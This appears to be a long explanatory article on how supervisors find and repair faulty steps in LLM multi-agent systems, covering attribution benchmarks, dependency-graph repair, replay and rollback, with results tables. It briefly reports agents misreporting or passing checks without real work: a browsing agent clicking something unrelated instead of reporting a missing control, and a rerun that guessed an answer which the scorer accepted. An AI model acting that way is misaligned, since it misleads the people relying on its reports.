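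Without seeing the correct answers, the trained model found the right step in 20.7% of Who&When's Magentic-One runs, up from 3.5% before training. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 19.0%, one run fewer out of 58, but was slightly ahead on the CaptainAgent runs. The trained model's main advantage is therefore being small and cheap to run.

One example shows why the faulty step is hard to find. A system had to find which region sold the most infant formula, and it named the wrong one. The untrained Qwen3-8B blamed a programming error at step 6. The trained model blamed step 2, where a browsing agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date. Later steps used that file, and evidence of the mistake appeared only at step 11.

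### Following an error through the run

Several methods from 2026 try to separate such causes from their symptoms by tracing which steps used which information. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) presents one called CHIEF. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then draws arrows between steps that pass data to one another and describes a successful result for each subtask. Starting from the end of the run, CHIEF looks for subtasks that missed their goals, then for suspicious agents within them, and finally for suspicious steps.

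CHIEF next checks whether each suspicious step received bad input or mishandled good input. It doesn't blame a step that only passed on an earlier error, or one whose error a later agent corrected. In a loop, CHIEF blames the orchestrator if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and blames the other agent if that agent still fails after the orchestrator tries sensible alternatives.

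The graph doesn't help much by itself. On the Magentic-One runs, with the correct answer shown, adding only the graph raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. The full method reached 29% step accuracy and 78% agent accuracy. The backward search and the checks for inherited errors seem to make the graph usable.

Error-propagation methods also use a graph, but they reconstruct how the error spread before choosing suspects. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called EMFA, which starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that step relied on. A language model then reads the traced steps in order and marks where an error appears, where it changes, and where an agent corrects it. A separate search looks for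 loops in which the agents make no progress. The two searches supply up to four suspects, and the model judges which correction would have saved the run.

That last decision is a prediction, because neither EMFA nor CHIEF reruns anything. An older method, FAMAS, reruns the failed task many times and compares the resulting trajectories statistically. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, FAMAS uses about 432,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF and 22,000 for reading the log once.

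### The best scores on Who&When

Newer models are also much better at attributing failures from the log alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several current models with direct prompts and no graph or special training. The table compares some of the results with those of the specialised methods, all as percentages.

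| Method | Model | Correct answer shown | Agent, CaptainAgent | Step, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
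| Direct prompt | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Direct prompt | Opus 5 | Not stated | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

FAMAS, from 2025, still has a slightly higher step score on the Magentic-One runs, at 41.4% with the correct answer shown, but it scores only 23.8% on the CaptainAgent runs. It may need long logs to have enough to compare.

No method is clearly the best. EMFA's lead over CHIEF in step accuracy on Magentic-One, when neither is given the answer, is two runs out of 58. The percentages for direct prompts imply that Zheng and colleagues tested on only 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so one Magentic-One run changes their scores in the last two columns by 3.6 points. A plain prompt to a strong current model seems to do about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model.

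A newer model doesn't automatically improve the elaborate methods either. EMFA found the right step in 50% of the CaptainAgent runs with GPT-4o, but in about 40% with three newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its prompts and rules may especially suit GPT-4o or the conventions of the people who labelled this benchmark.

### Seeing what each agent saw

The logs in Who&When record what the agents produced but not what they received. If an agent gives an outdated figure, the log may not show whether another agent supplied it or the agent made it up. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the agent at fault from the log.

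The TraceElephant benchmark records the complete input to every step, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design. It contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent system that repairs software. Each run comes with a working copy of the system, so a judge can rerun parts of it.

With the full record and the correct answer, a judge that could search the trace named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. The abstract's "up to 76%" improvement is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a difference of 13 percentage points. This is still good evidence that inputs matter, because the runs and the judging method stayed the same. Engineers can also easily add inputs to the record, since they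 control what their systems log.

Letting the judge rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses helped less. It found the right step in 73 of the 220 runs, up from 67 without reruns. The gain of six runs could easily be chance, unless the judge kept all 67 it already had right. Hiding the correct answer from the judge lowered the step score from 30.3% to 26.1% without reruns and from 33.3% to 27.6% with them. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a supervisor that works on live requests, where nobody knows the answer yet.

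Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found the right step for 8% of the failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third. Most Magentic-One failures begin early, often in the orchestrator's first plan. An early mistake may look harmless until the work built on it goes wrong much later.

### Information that the model doesn't use

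Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it in their answers. They studied seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. As a model reads a log, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to use the activations at the end of each step to score how likely that step was to have caused the failure. They took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

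The probes found the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods for every model on both kinds of run. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

That name is probably too strong. The probe was trained on labelled runs, while the prompted model had no examples, so the probe could have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. If the faulty step is often an early one, or often the browsing agent's, the probe could score higher just by detecting the step's position or author from the activations. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the step number and the agent's name would help test this. The researchers also trained probes at two places in every layer of each model, but don't explain how they chose the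 ones they report.

In their second experiment, the researchers changed the model's answers by adjusting some of its attention heads, the parts that move information from one place in the text to another. Using labelled runs, they found some heads that tended to focus on the culprit step and others that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. On new runs, they used a vote among the first group to pick a step, then adjusted the second group to push the model towards writing that step's number. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs to 30.2%, twice that of the best prompt.

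This is better evidence that the models contain usable information, though the choice of heads could reflect the same patterns in the benchmark. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the study gives no such results for large models. Greater capability seems to help a great deal. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, current large models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 8% to 22% for small models given the same kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues still argue that greater size alone won't solve the problem, because performance didn't rise steadily with size among the small models.

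### Is there one right answer?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues object to the scoring that all these methods use. Several changes can each fix the same failed run, so there may be no single agent to blame. In the bakery example with a checking agent, correcting either the research agent or the checking agent gives 25%. A benchmark that accepts only one of these agents as the answer counts the other as wrong.

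They reviewed 29 of Who&When's Magentic-One runs and considered the official label doubtful in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt had its own mistake. Five involved a failure of coordination. In one run, for example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

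GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear runs but only 7% of the 14 doubtful ones. Some of what looks like poor attribution may therefore be disagreement about labels, though GPT-5 also got almost half of the clear runs wrong. The reviewers began by comparing the models' answers with the labels, so they may have been more likely to doubt labels that the models' answers didn't match.

DoVer, short for "do, then verify", treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it. It first divides a failed log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the system made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a suspicious step and agent, explains what went wrong, and writes a specific change to either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction that the orchestrator gives another agent. DoVer then restores the system to its state just before that step, inserts the change and lets the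 agents continue. It tests each change three times to allow for chance.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as partly validated if the change brought clear progress but too few reruns succeeded. It counts the diagnosis as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns but made little progress. If the agents mostly didn't carry out the change, the result is inconclusive. The first three rows of the table come from Magentic-One, and the last comes from a system of agents that solve school mathematics problems. Both systems ran on GPT-4o.

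| Failed tasks | Changes tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The success rates are per rerun rather than per task. GAIA tasks from Who&When had an average of about four changes, each rerun three times, so the share of tasks with at least one success could be much higher than 17.6%.

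In a validated case, the browsing agent was scrolling aimlessly through an archive of astronomy pictures. DoVer told it to search by keyword within the right week, and the system found the answer. In a refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a file of train data. DoVer told it to open the file, but the file was already open, and the run failed as before. The diagnosis could have seemed plausible from the log alone, but the rerun showed it was wrong.

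These rates don't measure how well DoVer would work on live requests, because the model that wrote the changes could see the correct answer. The model was supposed to make only minimal changes, but knowing the answer makes it much easier to choose a promising direction. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also compared DoVer with two methods that criticise and revise a finished answer, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. They didn't compare it with rerunning from the same step without a change, which is needed to tell whether a rescue came from the diagnosis or from luck.

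Testing also can't fully establish which agent was to blame. A rerun can succeed because the new instruction worked around the real mistake, and it can fail even when the diagnosis was right, if the correction was poor. A successful test mainly shows that the supervisor intervened in a useful place, which matters more for repair than knowing who was to blame.

### What accuracy means for repair

Suppose a supervisor names the labelled step with probability $s$. Let $u$ be the chance that its repair rescues the run when it has named that step, and $w$ the chance when it has named another. Then

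$$P(\text{rescue}) = su + (1 - s)w.$$

As an invented example, if a supervisor's attribution accuracy $s$ is 0.3, and repairs work with probability $u = 0.5$ at the right step and $w = 0.2$ at other steps, the supervisor rescues 29% of failed runs. Raising $s$ to 0.5 increases this to only 35%. Attribution accuracy matters much less when repairs at other steps often work than when they rarely do. Benchmarks like Who&When measure $s$ but not $u$ or $w$.

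A supervisor that blames the wrong step can still rescue the run if that step comes before the real mistake. If the error is at step 6 and the supervisor restarts the run at step 4, some correct work is lost, but the agent at step 6 gets another chance, perhaps with better input. If the supervisor restarts at step 8, the error stays in the record, and the run recovers only if a later agent notices it. Step accuracy scores both guesses as equally wrong, but for repair it's usually better to guess too early than too late.

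A supervisor can also blame the right agent and still fail to repair the run. In one of DoVer's inconclusive cases, the system needed a link at the bottom of a long web page, and DoVer gave the browsing agent a new instruction to go straight there. The agent had no tool for doing so and scrolled down one screen instead. Rewording the instruction could not have made up for the missing tool. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could rescue three GAIA tasks that had been inconclusive. A lasting patch can make the system worse, as Yoon and Kim found when they patched the most-blamed module in their pipeline.

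Zhang, Wang and colleagues give some evidence that imperfect attribution can help. They gave each failed system their trained model's explanation of the failure, which didn't draw on the correct answer, and let it try again for up to three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2% across several systems and benchmarks, although the same model had found the exact step in only 21% to 37% of Who&When's runs. Feedback from GPT-4.1, using an older method called CRITIC, made performance worse despite the extra rounds, so retrying alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But they didn't test retries without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations.

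MapCoder-Lite's supervisor has an easier task than the judges in these benchmarks. It chooses among three agents that each act once, so identifying the agent also identifies the step, and it sees the test log with the expected output. Its accuracy could be well above the scores on Who&When, where a judge may have to search 130 steps. Those scores are a better guide for supervisors of long, open-ended runs, in which agents act many times and no test provides the expected output.

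## How is one segment regenerated during a run without breaking the rest?

When a supervisor has one agent redo its output, every later output that relied on the old version may be out of date. Replacing only the faulty text leaves some parts of the run based on the new version and others on the old. Rerunning everything avoids this, but it takes more computation and gives agents that got their part right a chance to get it wrong. A good repair therefore depends on knowing which outputs relied on which others.

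### What one correction makes stale

Suppose five agents write a one-page profile of the bakery whose revenue grew from \$400,000 to \$500,000. A research agent reads the revenue figures from a table, a calculating agent works out the growth rate, and a writing agent turns the figures and the rate into a paragraph. A history agent writes a paragraph about the bakery's past from its website, and an editing agent combines the two paragraphs. The history agent is on a side branch because it neither uses the revenue figures nor affects them.

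If the research agent misreads the second figure as \$450,000, the growth rate, the revenue paragraph and the finished profile are all wrong, but the history paragraph is fine. In general, a repair to agent $i$ has to rerun that agent and its descendants $D(i)$, which are all the agents that its output reaches, directly or through other agents. If $c_j$ is the cost of running agent $j$, the repair costs

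$$c_i + \sum_{j \in D(i)} c_j.$$

The table uses invented token counts of 2,000 for research, 500 for calculating, 1,000 for writing, 3,000 for history and 1,500 for editing. A full rerun uses 8,000 tokens.

| Agent at fault | Must rerun | Can keep | Tokens | Share of a full rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Research, calculating, writing, editing | History | 5,000 | 63% |
| Calculating | Calculating, writing, editing | Research, history | 3,000 | 38% |
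| Writing | Writing, editing | Research, calculating, history | 2,500 | 31% |
| History | History, editing | Research, calculating, writing | 4,500 | 56% |
| Editing | Editing | All the others | 1,500 | 19% |

These figures don't include the tokens the supervisor uses. If it uses more than 3,000 to read the trajectory, repairing a research error this way uses more tokens than starting again.

Some descendants of a wrong output may still be right. If the revenue paragraph said only that revenue grew, correcting the figure wouldn't affect it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, studied this in agents that store and reuse conclusions. In their controlled tests, a language model recorded which earlier items materially supported each conclusion. Following only those links reached 95% to 100% of the stale items, and at greater depth it covered only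 about half of all descendants. On public questions that require a chain of lookups, nearly every descendant was stale, so this selection would save little.

Replacing one output does not update the later outputs that were built from it. If someone corrects the revenue figure in an earlier output but reruns nothing, the finished profile still reports the old figure and a rise of 12.5%. If they also correct the figure in the profile, it no longer matches the growth rate. *CausalFlow* (2026), which presents a method for finding and repairing faulty steps, models a run as a chain in which each step depends on all the steps before it, so replacing one step means rerunning every later step. This updates every affected step, but if the history agent ran after the research agent, it would be rerun unnecessarily and might introduce a new mistake.

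Selective repair depends on an accurate record of which data each agent used. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) built dependency graphs from the data that agents read, and found that such graphs can miss options an agent never looked at. For example, an agent might approve an order because its price is under a limit, without opening the rules for larger orders. If the price later rises above the limit, those rules matter, but the graph has no link to them. On 60 workflows, each run twice with gpt-6.1-sol, repair with an improved graph was 100% accurate, the same as giving the model everything, and cost an estimated 4% less. With gpt-6-luna, a weaker model, repair with the graph was 84.8% accurate, compared with 99.6% when the model was given everything, and a 4% saving does not justify that risk.

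A more cautious database algorithm, called Delete and Rederive, removes every record that a change might affect, then restores those that still have support. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes it as a precedent for agents and suggests rechecking more of the run when the effects of a change are uncertain. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a similar idea, keeping a suspect result if a trusted source independently supports it.

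### When the symptom appears after the cause

A system that notices a fault late has to go back past steps that seemed to work. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that prepare software projects for testing. In one attempt to set up DataHub, a project with a web interface, an agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The installation succeeded, but this version lacked an older function that the web interface needed, and the failure appeared only at the fourteenth command. Going back one command would have left the wrong version in place.

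HerAgent groups commands into blocks, each with one purpose and its own check. When a block passes, HerAgent saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the commands run. When a block fails, HerAgent first tries to fix it from the snapshot just before it. If that doesn't work, it uses a language model to identify from the logs an earlier block that is the likely cause. HerAgent then restores the snapshot from before that block, repairs the block and reruns everything after it. For DataHub, it keeps the first block, which installed system packages, and reruns the other three.

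When an earlier block changes, HerAgent discards every later block, including any that didn't depend on it. This avoids the need for a complete dependency graph, but HerAgent has to redo side branches that the change didn't affect.

Across four benchmarks, HerAgent went back to an earlier block in 20 projects and ended with a working setup in 14 of them. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 would have succeeded if the agent had started again, so the benefit of going back is uncertain. Going back took an average of 10 to 38 minutes on three of the benchmarks, while a repair within a block averaged less than five.

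An experiment on 54 projects from SetupBench, one of the four benchmarks, gives better evidence about the units of repair. The full system set up 90.7% of the projects. Splitting the commands into eight fixed chunks instead of blocks with a purpose reduced this to 48.1%. A repair can also seem to work while the saved setup script still contains the fault. Another version of the system fixed failures in the running container but didn't write the fixes back into the script. In that version, 66.7% of the projects passed the block checks in the container, but only 25.9% passed the benchmark's test after a clean rerun of the script.

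### Actions that a rerun can't undo

Restoring a container works because everything the commands changed is inside it. If the editing agent had already emailed the wrong profile to the bakery's owner, restoring a snapshot would not unsend the message, and a replay might send it again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a system can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which it can reverse only in part. The system can send a correction after an email and may be able to cancel a booked ticket for a fee, but some actions have no practical remedy.

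A supervisor therefore needs options besides replay. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists withdrawing invalid results, compensating for external effects and continuing along a different path. Compensation has limits too, because restoring a local file doesn't prove that nobody saw what the agent disclosed (*Can You Undo It?*, 2026).

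Even repeating a failed action can be risky, because when a connection times out, the agent doesn't know whether its message went out. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), one set of instructions tells agents to check before they repeat anything that sends, charges or creates. In the paper's test environment, a sent email can take up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so an agent that checks too early may send it twice. A safer tool accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

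Delaying the action avoids much of this trouble. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back external effects until it has validated the whole sequence of steps. The profile would then wait in an outbox while the checks ran. Delaying is harder when later steps need a reply to the message. Such protection is still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a way to roll back in only 27.

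### Where to put the checks

Repair takes the least work before another agent uses the faulty output, because no other output depends on it yet. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, measured this in a five-stage pipeline that diagnoses an online payment service failure. Each stage's output must pass a format check before any other stage can read it. They removed a required field from the third stage's output. Retrying only that stage used 436 tokens, while a version of the pipeline that reran stages three to five used 1,632.

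A single prompt for the whole task, however, used 904 tokens, while the pipeline used 2,716 in a normal run. Both solved the task every time. The third stage would have to fail nearly four times in every run before its smaller retries made the pipeline use fewer tokens than the single prompt. Without deliberate damage, only 2 of 100 stage executions failed the format check. Selective repair reduces the tokens needed to fix a pipeline, but it doesn't by itself justify building one.

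A format check can't detect a wrong number in the right field. Singh and Pawar tested checks on the numbers themselves. In their pipeline, a research agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer produces a narrative, and a reviewer checks it for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The researchers altered 346 figures in the research agent's output, changing most of them by 15% to 40%, and counted how many false claims reached the final report.

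| Checks | False claims that survived | Reports with no false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After every hand-off | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the final check's poor result to information lost along the way. In their example, a false figure of \$71.2 billion for Boeing's costs becomes "an 8.3% YoY increase" and then part of a sentence about supply chains. The reviewer, which has no access to the filing, approves the sentence. A check at that point would have to work backwards from the prose to the original figure.

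That loss is real, but the experiment overstates its effect. The final check could flag false claims, but no agent ran after it to correct them, so it could hardly have lowered the survival rate however many it flagged. In a separate experiment, a program that compared the text with reference figures detected 91.9% of the false claims after the first agent and 67.1% after the last. About a quarter of the claims became undetectable to the program after later agents ran, but a final check that could send a report back might have removed many of those it could still detect.

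The evidence for checking early is still good. The check after the research agent caught 75.4% of the false claims, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. The last check caught only 10.7%, but by then just 24.6% were left, so this result shows little about how a late check would do alone. All the checks compared figures with known reference values. A live system would have to find those values in the filings first and would probably catch fewer errors.

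Catching an error doesn't guarantee a repair. In 87 of 266 cases, the next agent left out the false figure but didn't include the correct one that the check had supplied. Partly because of these gaps, the reports with checks at every hand-off also scored lower for internal consistency, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Correct figures earned no points in this score.

### A supervisor that changes what agents read next

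*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, a supervisor that steps in during a run. It changes what an agent reads before its next step, so it does not need to rerun earlier work.

Having the supervisor, a language model, review every step would be expensive, so a simple program determines when to call it. The program calls the supervisor when a step produces an explicit error, an agent repeats the same action five times in a row, a tool returns more than 3,000 characters, or a sub-agent submits its final report. It also calls the supervisor at regular intervals to look for wasted effort (every eighth step on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web research).

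The supervisor's options depend on why it was called. After an error, it can correct the text the agent has just received, add a hint, or ask a separate agent to verify something. If it suspects wasted effort, it can add a hint or let the agent continue. If a result is too long, it can only replace the result with a cleaner version. The supervisor can't rewrite the agents' standing instructions or go back to an earlier step.

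Lin and colleagues limit the supervisor to two hints per sub-task so that it can't keep correcting an agent that doesn't respond. The limit keeps the cost down, but a hard sub-task may remain unsolved.

In one GAIA task, an agent had to find a story that a maker of dog harnesses posted on 8 December 2022. The agent was scrolling through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search by date instead. The agent then found the story and the answer, "bacon". Without a supervisor, the agent failed the task, but it also searched a different company's website, and Lin and colleagues don't credit the supervisor with choosing the right site. The example therefore shows how a hint can save steps, but not that the run succeeded because of the hint.

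With GPT-4.1, SupervisorAgent reduced the average number of tokens per GAIA task from about 528,000 to 371,000, a 29.68% reduction after counting the supervisor's own tokens. The success rate was 50.91% with and without it. Tasks took 37% longer, mainly because shortening long results took time. On the 30 GAIA tasks that used the most tokens, the success rate rose from 40% to 46.7%, a difference of only two tasks (14 instead of 12). On two of the five other benchmarks, the score fell by about one point.

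SupervisorAgent saves money, but there is little evidence that it makes answers more reliable. Its triggers help explain why. If a research agent misreads \$500,000 as \$450,000 in a short table, there is no error message, repetition or long result to trigger the supervisor, so it would probably catch the mistake only by luck.

### Dittany's graph of expected results

Dittany starts from what the task still needs, rather than from the agent at fault as other supervisors do. Before the run, a language model lists the requirements in the user's request and separates obligations from preferences. Dittany then plans the work as a graph. Each node is a subtask with an expected result and acceptance conditions that the result must meet. Each arrow connects a result to a subtask that needs it.

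In an example from *Dittany*, a user wants a seven-day trip for five people to three cities, with family accommodation and a budget of \$3,000. One subtask chooses the cities, another finds lodging and transport, and a third assembles the itinerary. The lodging and transport information must be complete, and the total cost must stay within the budget. Dittany turns each condition into a check, using ordinary code where possible, such as for adding up costs, and a language model where a condition needs interpretation. A result that passes its checks becomes available to later subtasks.

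If a check fails and the agent already has everything it needs, Dittany redoes or corrects that one action. If something is missing, or the remaining plan can't work, it adds or revises subtasks.

The trip needs both kinds of repair. First, the agent that researches lodging and transport returns a response that breaks off partway. The agent already has the list of cities, so Dittany runs it again. Then the itinerary combines \$2,880 for lodging with \$720 for transport, which is \$600 over budget. Each record is valid on its own, so checking them separately would not catch the problem. Keeping the transport leaves \$2,280 for lodging, but none of the options found so far is both cheap enough and suitable for the family, so asking the assembling agent to choose again would fail. Dittany adds a new search for lodging, finds a suitable option for \$1,980, and ends with an itinerary that costs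 \$2,700.

Failure attribution would be little help here because every agent did acceptable work and the failure appeared only when the system combined the results. The supervisor has to identify which result is missing and which ones it can keep.

Dittany also uses the graph to handle stale outputs. If a repair invalidates an accepted result, Dittany rechecks the finished subtasks that used it and leaves independent results alone. It doesn't repeat a failed fix with the same inputs. If it runs out of options or budget, it reports the conditions it couldn't meet rather than relaxing them.

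### Results on 9,000 tasks

Dittany's developers tested it on 30 open-source applications, with 300 tasks for each, and ran all the agents on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also ran or adapted four rival methods. Reflexion has a model criticise the previous attempt, then retries with the criticism in its prompt. Iterative Rollback restores the last checkpoint before a failure and reruns from there, moving further back if the failure persists. AgentTether diagnoses a failed run from a dependency graph and uses the diagnosis to guide a new run.

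| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.01% | 318.0 | |
| Reflexion | 63.48% | 494.6 | +55.5% |
| Iterative Rollback | 58.21% | 431.2 | +35.6% |
| SupervisorAgent | 48.39% | 494.7 | +55.6% |
| AgentTether | 50.41% | 451.4 | +42.0% |
| Dittany | 84.76% | 374.9 | +17.9% |

The gain of nearly 27 points over no repair is far too large to be chance, but eight of the 30 applications account for about 80% of the additional solved tasks. Without repair, each of these eight solved at most a third of its tasks. One of them, which analyses stocks, solved 2.67% of its tasks without repair and 98.67% with it. In 279 of its 300 tasks, the original output failed a requirement to report volatility, a measure of how much a price moves. Dittany calculated it from prices the agents had already collected. When an application makes the same omission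 almost every time, adding one line to its prompt might work as well and cost less than a repair in every run.

Dittany rescued 2,838 of the 3,779 tasks that failed without repair, but 431 of the tasks that succeeded without repair, about 8%, failed with Dittany. Some of these would probably have failed on a second run anyway, because the model's answers vary. Others may have failed because of false alarms, since 499 of the 4,257 failures Dittany reported weren't real. It also missed about a fifth of the real failures. DeepSeek V4 Flash did some of the checks during the runs and also graded the outputs that needed interpretation, so the grading may have missed the same errors as the checks. Programs graded the numerical results.

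When Dittany could repair only single actions, it solved 52.54% of the tasks, fewer than with no repair. When it could revise the plan but not repair single actions, it solved 69.17%. The paper doesn't explain why repairing only single actions lowered the success rate. Perhaps an unmet condition stopped later subtasks from running, whereas the original application would have carried on and sometimes produced an acceptable answer. If so, a strict check may need to be paired with a repair that can satisfy it.

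The scores of the rival methods need more caution. On one programming application, Reflexion and Iterative Rollback solved none of the tasks, although the application solved 70% of them without any repair. This suggests a problem with how the methods were connected to the application. Dittany can also use checks and repair templates written for particular kinds of task, which may give it an advantage that has little to do with its graph.

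Of the methods in Dittany's tests, SupervisorAgent differs most from the results its own developers reported. Those developers, Lin and colleagues, found an unchanged success rate on GAIA and 29.68% fewer tokens, while in Dittany's tests SupervisorAgent lowered the success rate by almost 10 points and used 55.6% more tokens. Both could be accurate, since the applications and models differed. But Dittany's developers graded SupervisorAgent the same way as the other methods on only five of the 30 applications. On those five, it averaged 52.3%, compared with 68.6% without repair. The whole deficit comes from one financial application, where it fell from 96.67% to 2.33%. On the other four, SupervisorAgent averaged 64.8%, slightly above the 61.6% without repair.

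Lin and colleagues had also tuned their supervisor to each setting. They used different review intervals for different benchmarks, and for one other agent system they raised the length that triggers a call from 3,000 to 10,000 characters. SupervisorAgent may therefore have performed poorly partly because it was used in new applications without that tuning.

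## Does supervision make the whole system more reliable than running it again?

A supervisor can fix more failed runs than a fresh attempt does, but it can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded, and few studies measure both effects. The runs it fixes are hard to count, because a failed task may succeed on the next attempt without any help.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing each time it retries a failed task. Three plain reruns would then solve $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the failed tasks, so a supervisor that solves half of them in three tries has added almost nothing. To account for this, researchers can use a resampling control, in which they rerun the same failed tasks the same number of times without a diagnosis and credit the supervisor only with its improvement over those reruns. The MapCoder-Lite experiments lacked this comparison.

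*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun that passed without fixing the original problem. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system couldn't extract the weather records in either the first run or the rerun. In the rerun it still answered 30%, with the caveat that it was relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark's scoring program accepted the answer.

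Reruns can also turn a success into a failure. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and reran each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. They had set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token, so even that setting doesn't make a multi-agent system repeatable.

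### Replaying a failed run up to a chosen step

Luan and colleagues collected failed runs from systems built with three multi-agent frameworks: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system attempted the same 200 web tasks, which included looking up information and changing things on a website. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset.

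The researchers built SymTrace to rerun only part of a failed run. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, along with the reply. For a replay, it restarts the system from the beginning but answers each request with the recorded reply instead of calling the model or tool. If a request doesn't match the recorded one, the replay stops. From a chosen step onwards, SymTrace lets requests through, so the system generates that step and everything after it afresh. SymTrace doesn't recreate changes to the outside world, so it returns a recorded "saved successfully" even if the website no longer holds the saved item.

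The researchers first tested whether replays preserve the original failure. For each run, three annotators independently marked the earliest step at which the error could have been corrected, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three agreed in 74% of the runs. Replaying from the marked step without guidance reproduced the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete reruns. The gap was about 26 percentage points when the replay kept at least nine recorded events, but only 10 when it kept two or three. Replays kept just two or three events in 71% of the runs, so most were close to a fresh start.

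### One targeted intervention against three reruns

The repair test used fixed rules, not the human labels, to check each completed step for four symptoms: a broken task requirement, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between what an agent planned, did and reported. When a rule found a symptom, a language model confirmed or rejected it. SymTrace then combined the model's confidence with a score that was higher for steps with direct evidence of a problem and enough of the run left to redo. The first step to reach a combined score of 0.50 became the intervention point. Neither the rules nor the model had access to the correct answer or the benchmark's verdict.

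SymTrace replayed the run up to that step and added a message listing the symptoms and their evidence. Luan and colleagues compared this with five alternatives. Two replayed the run to a random step or the last one, with a general instruction to check that step again. The other three restarted from the beginning.

| Method | Tries | Failures rescued (of 536) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last step, general instruction | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
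| Replay from a random step, general instruction | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Full rerun | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Replay from the suspicious step, symptoms listed | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

The targeted intervention did best on all three frameworks, and its advantage over full reruns was statistically significant on each. It used more API calls than the reruns (1,328 in total, compared with 1,021) but rescued more than twice as many runs per call.

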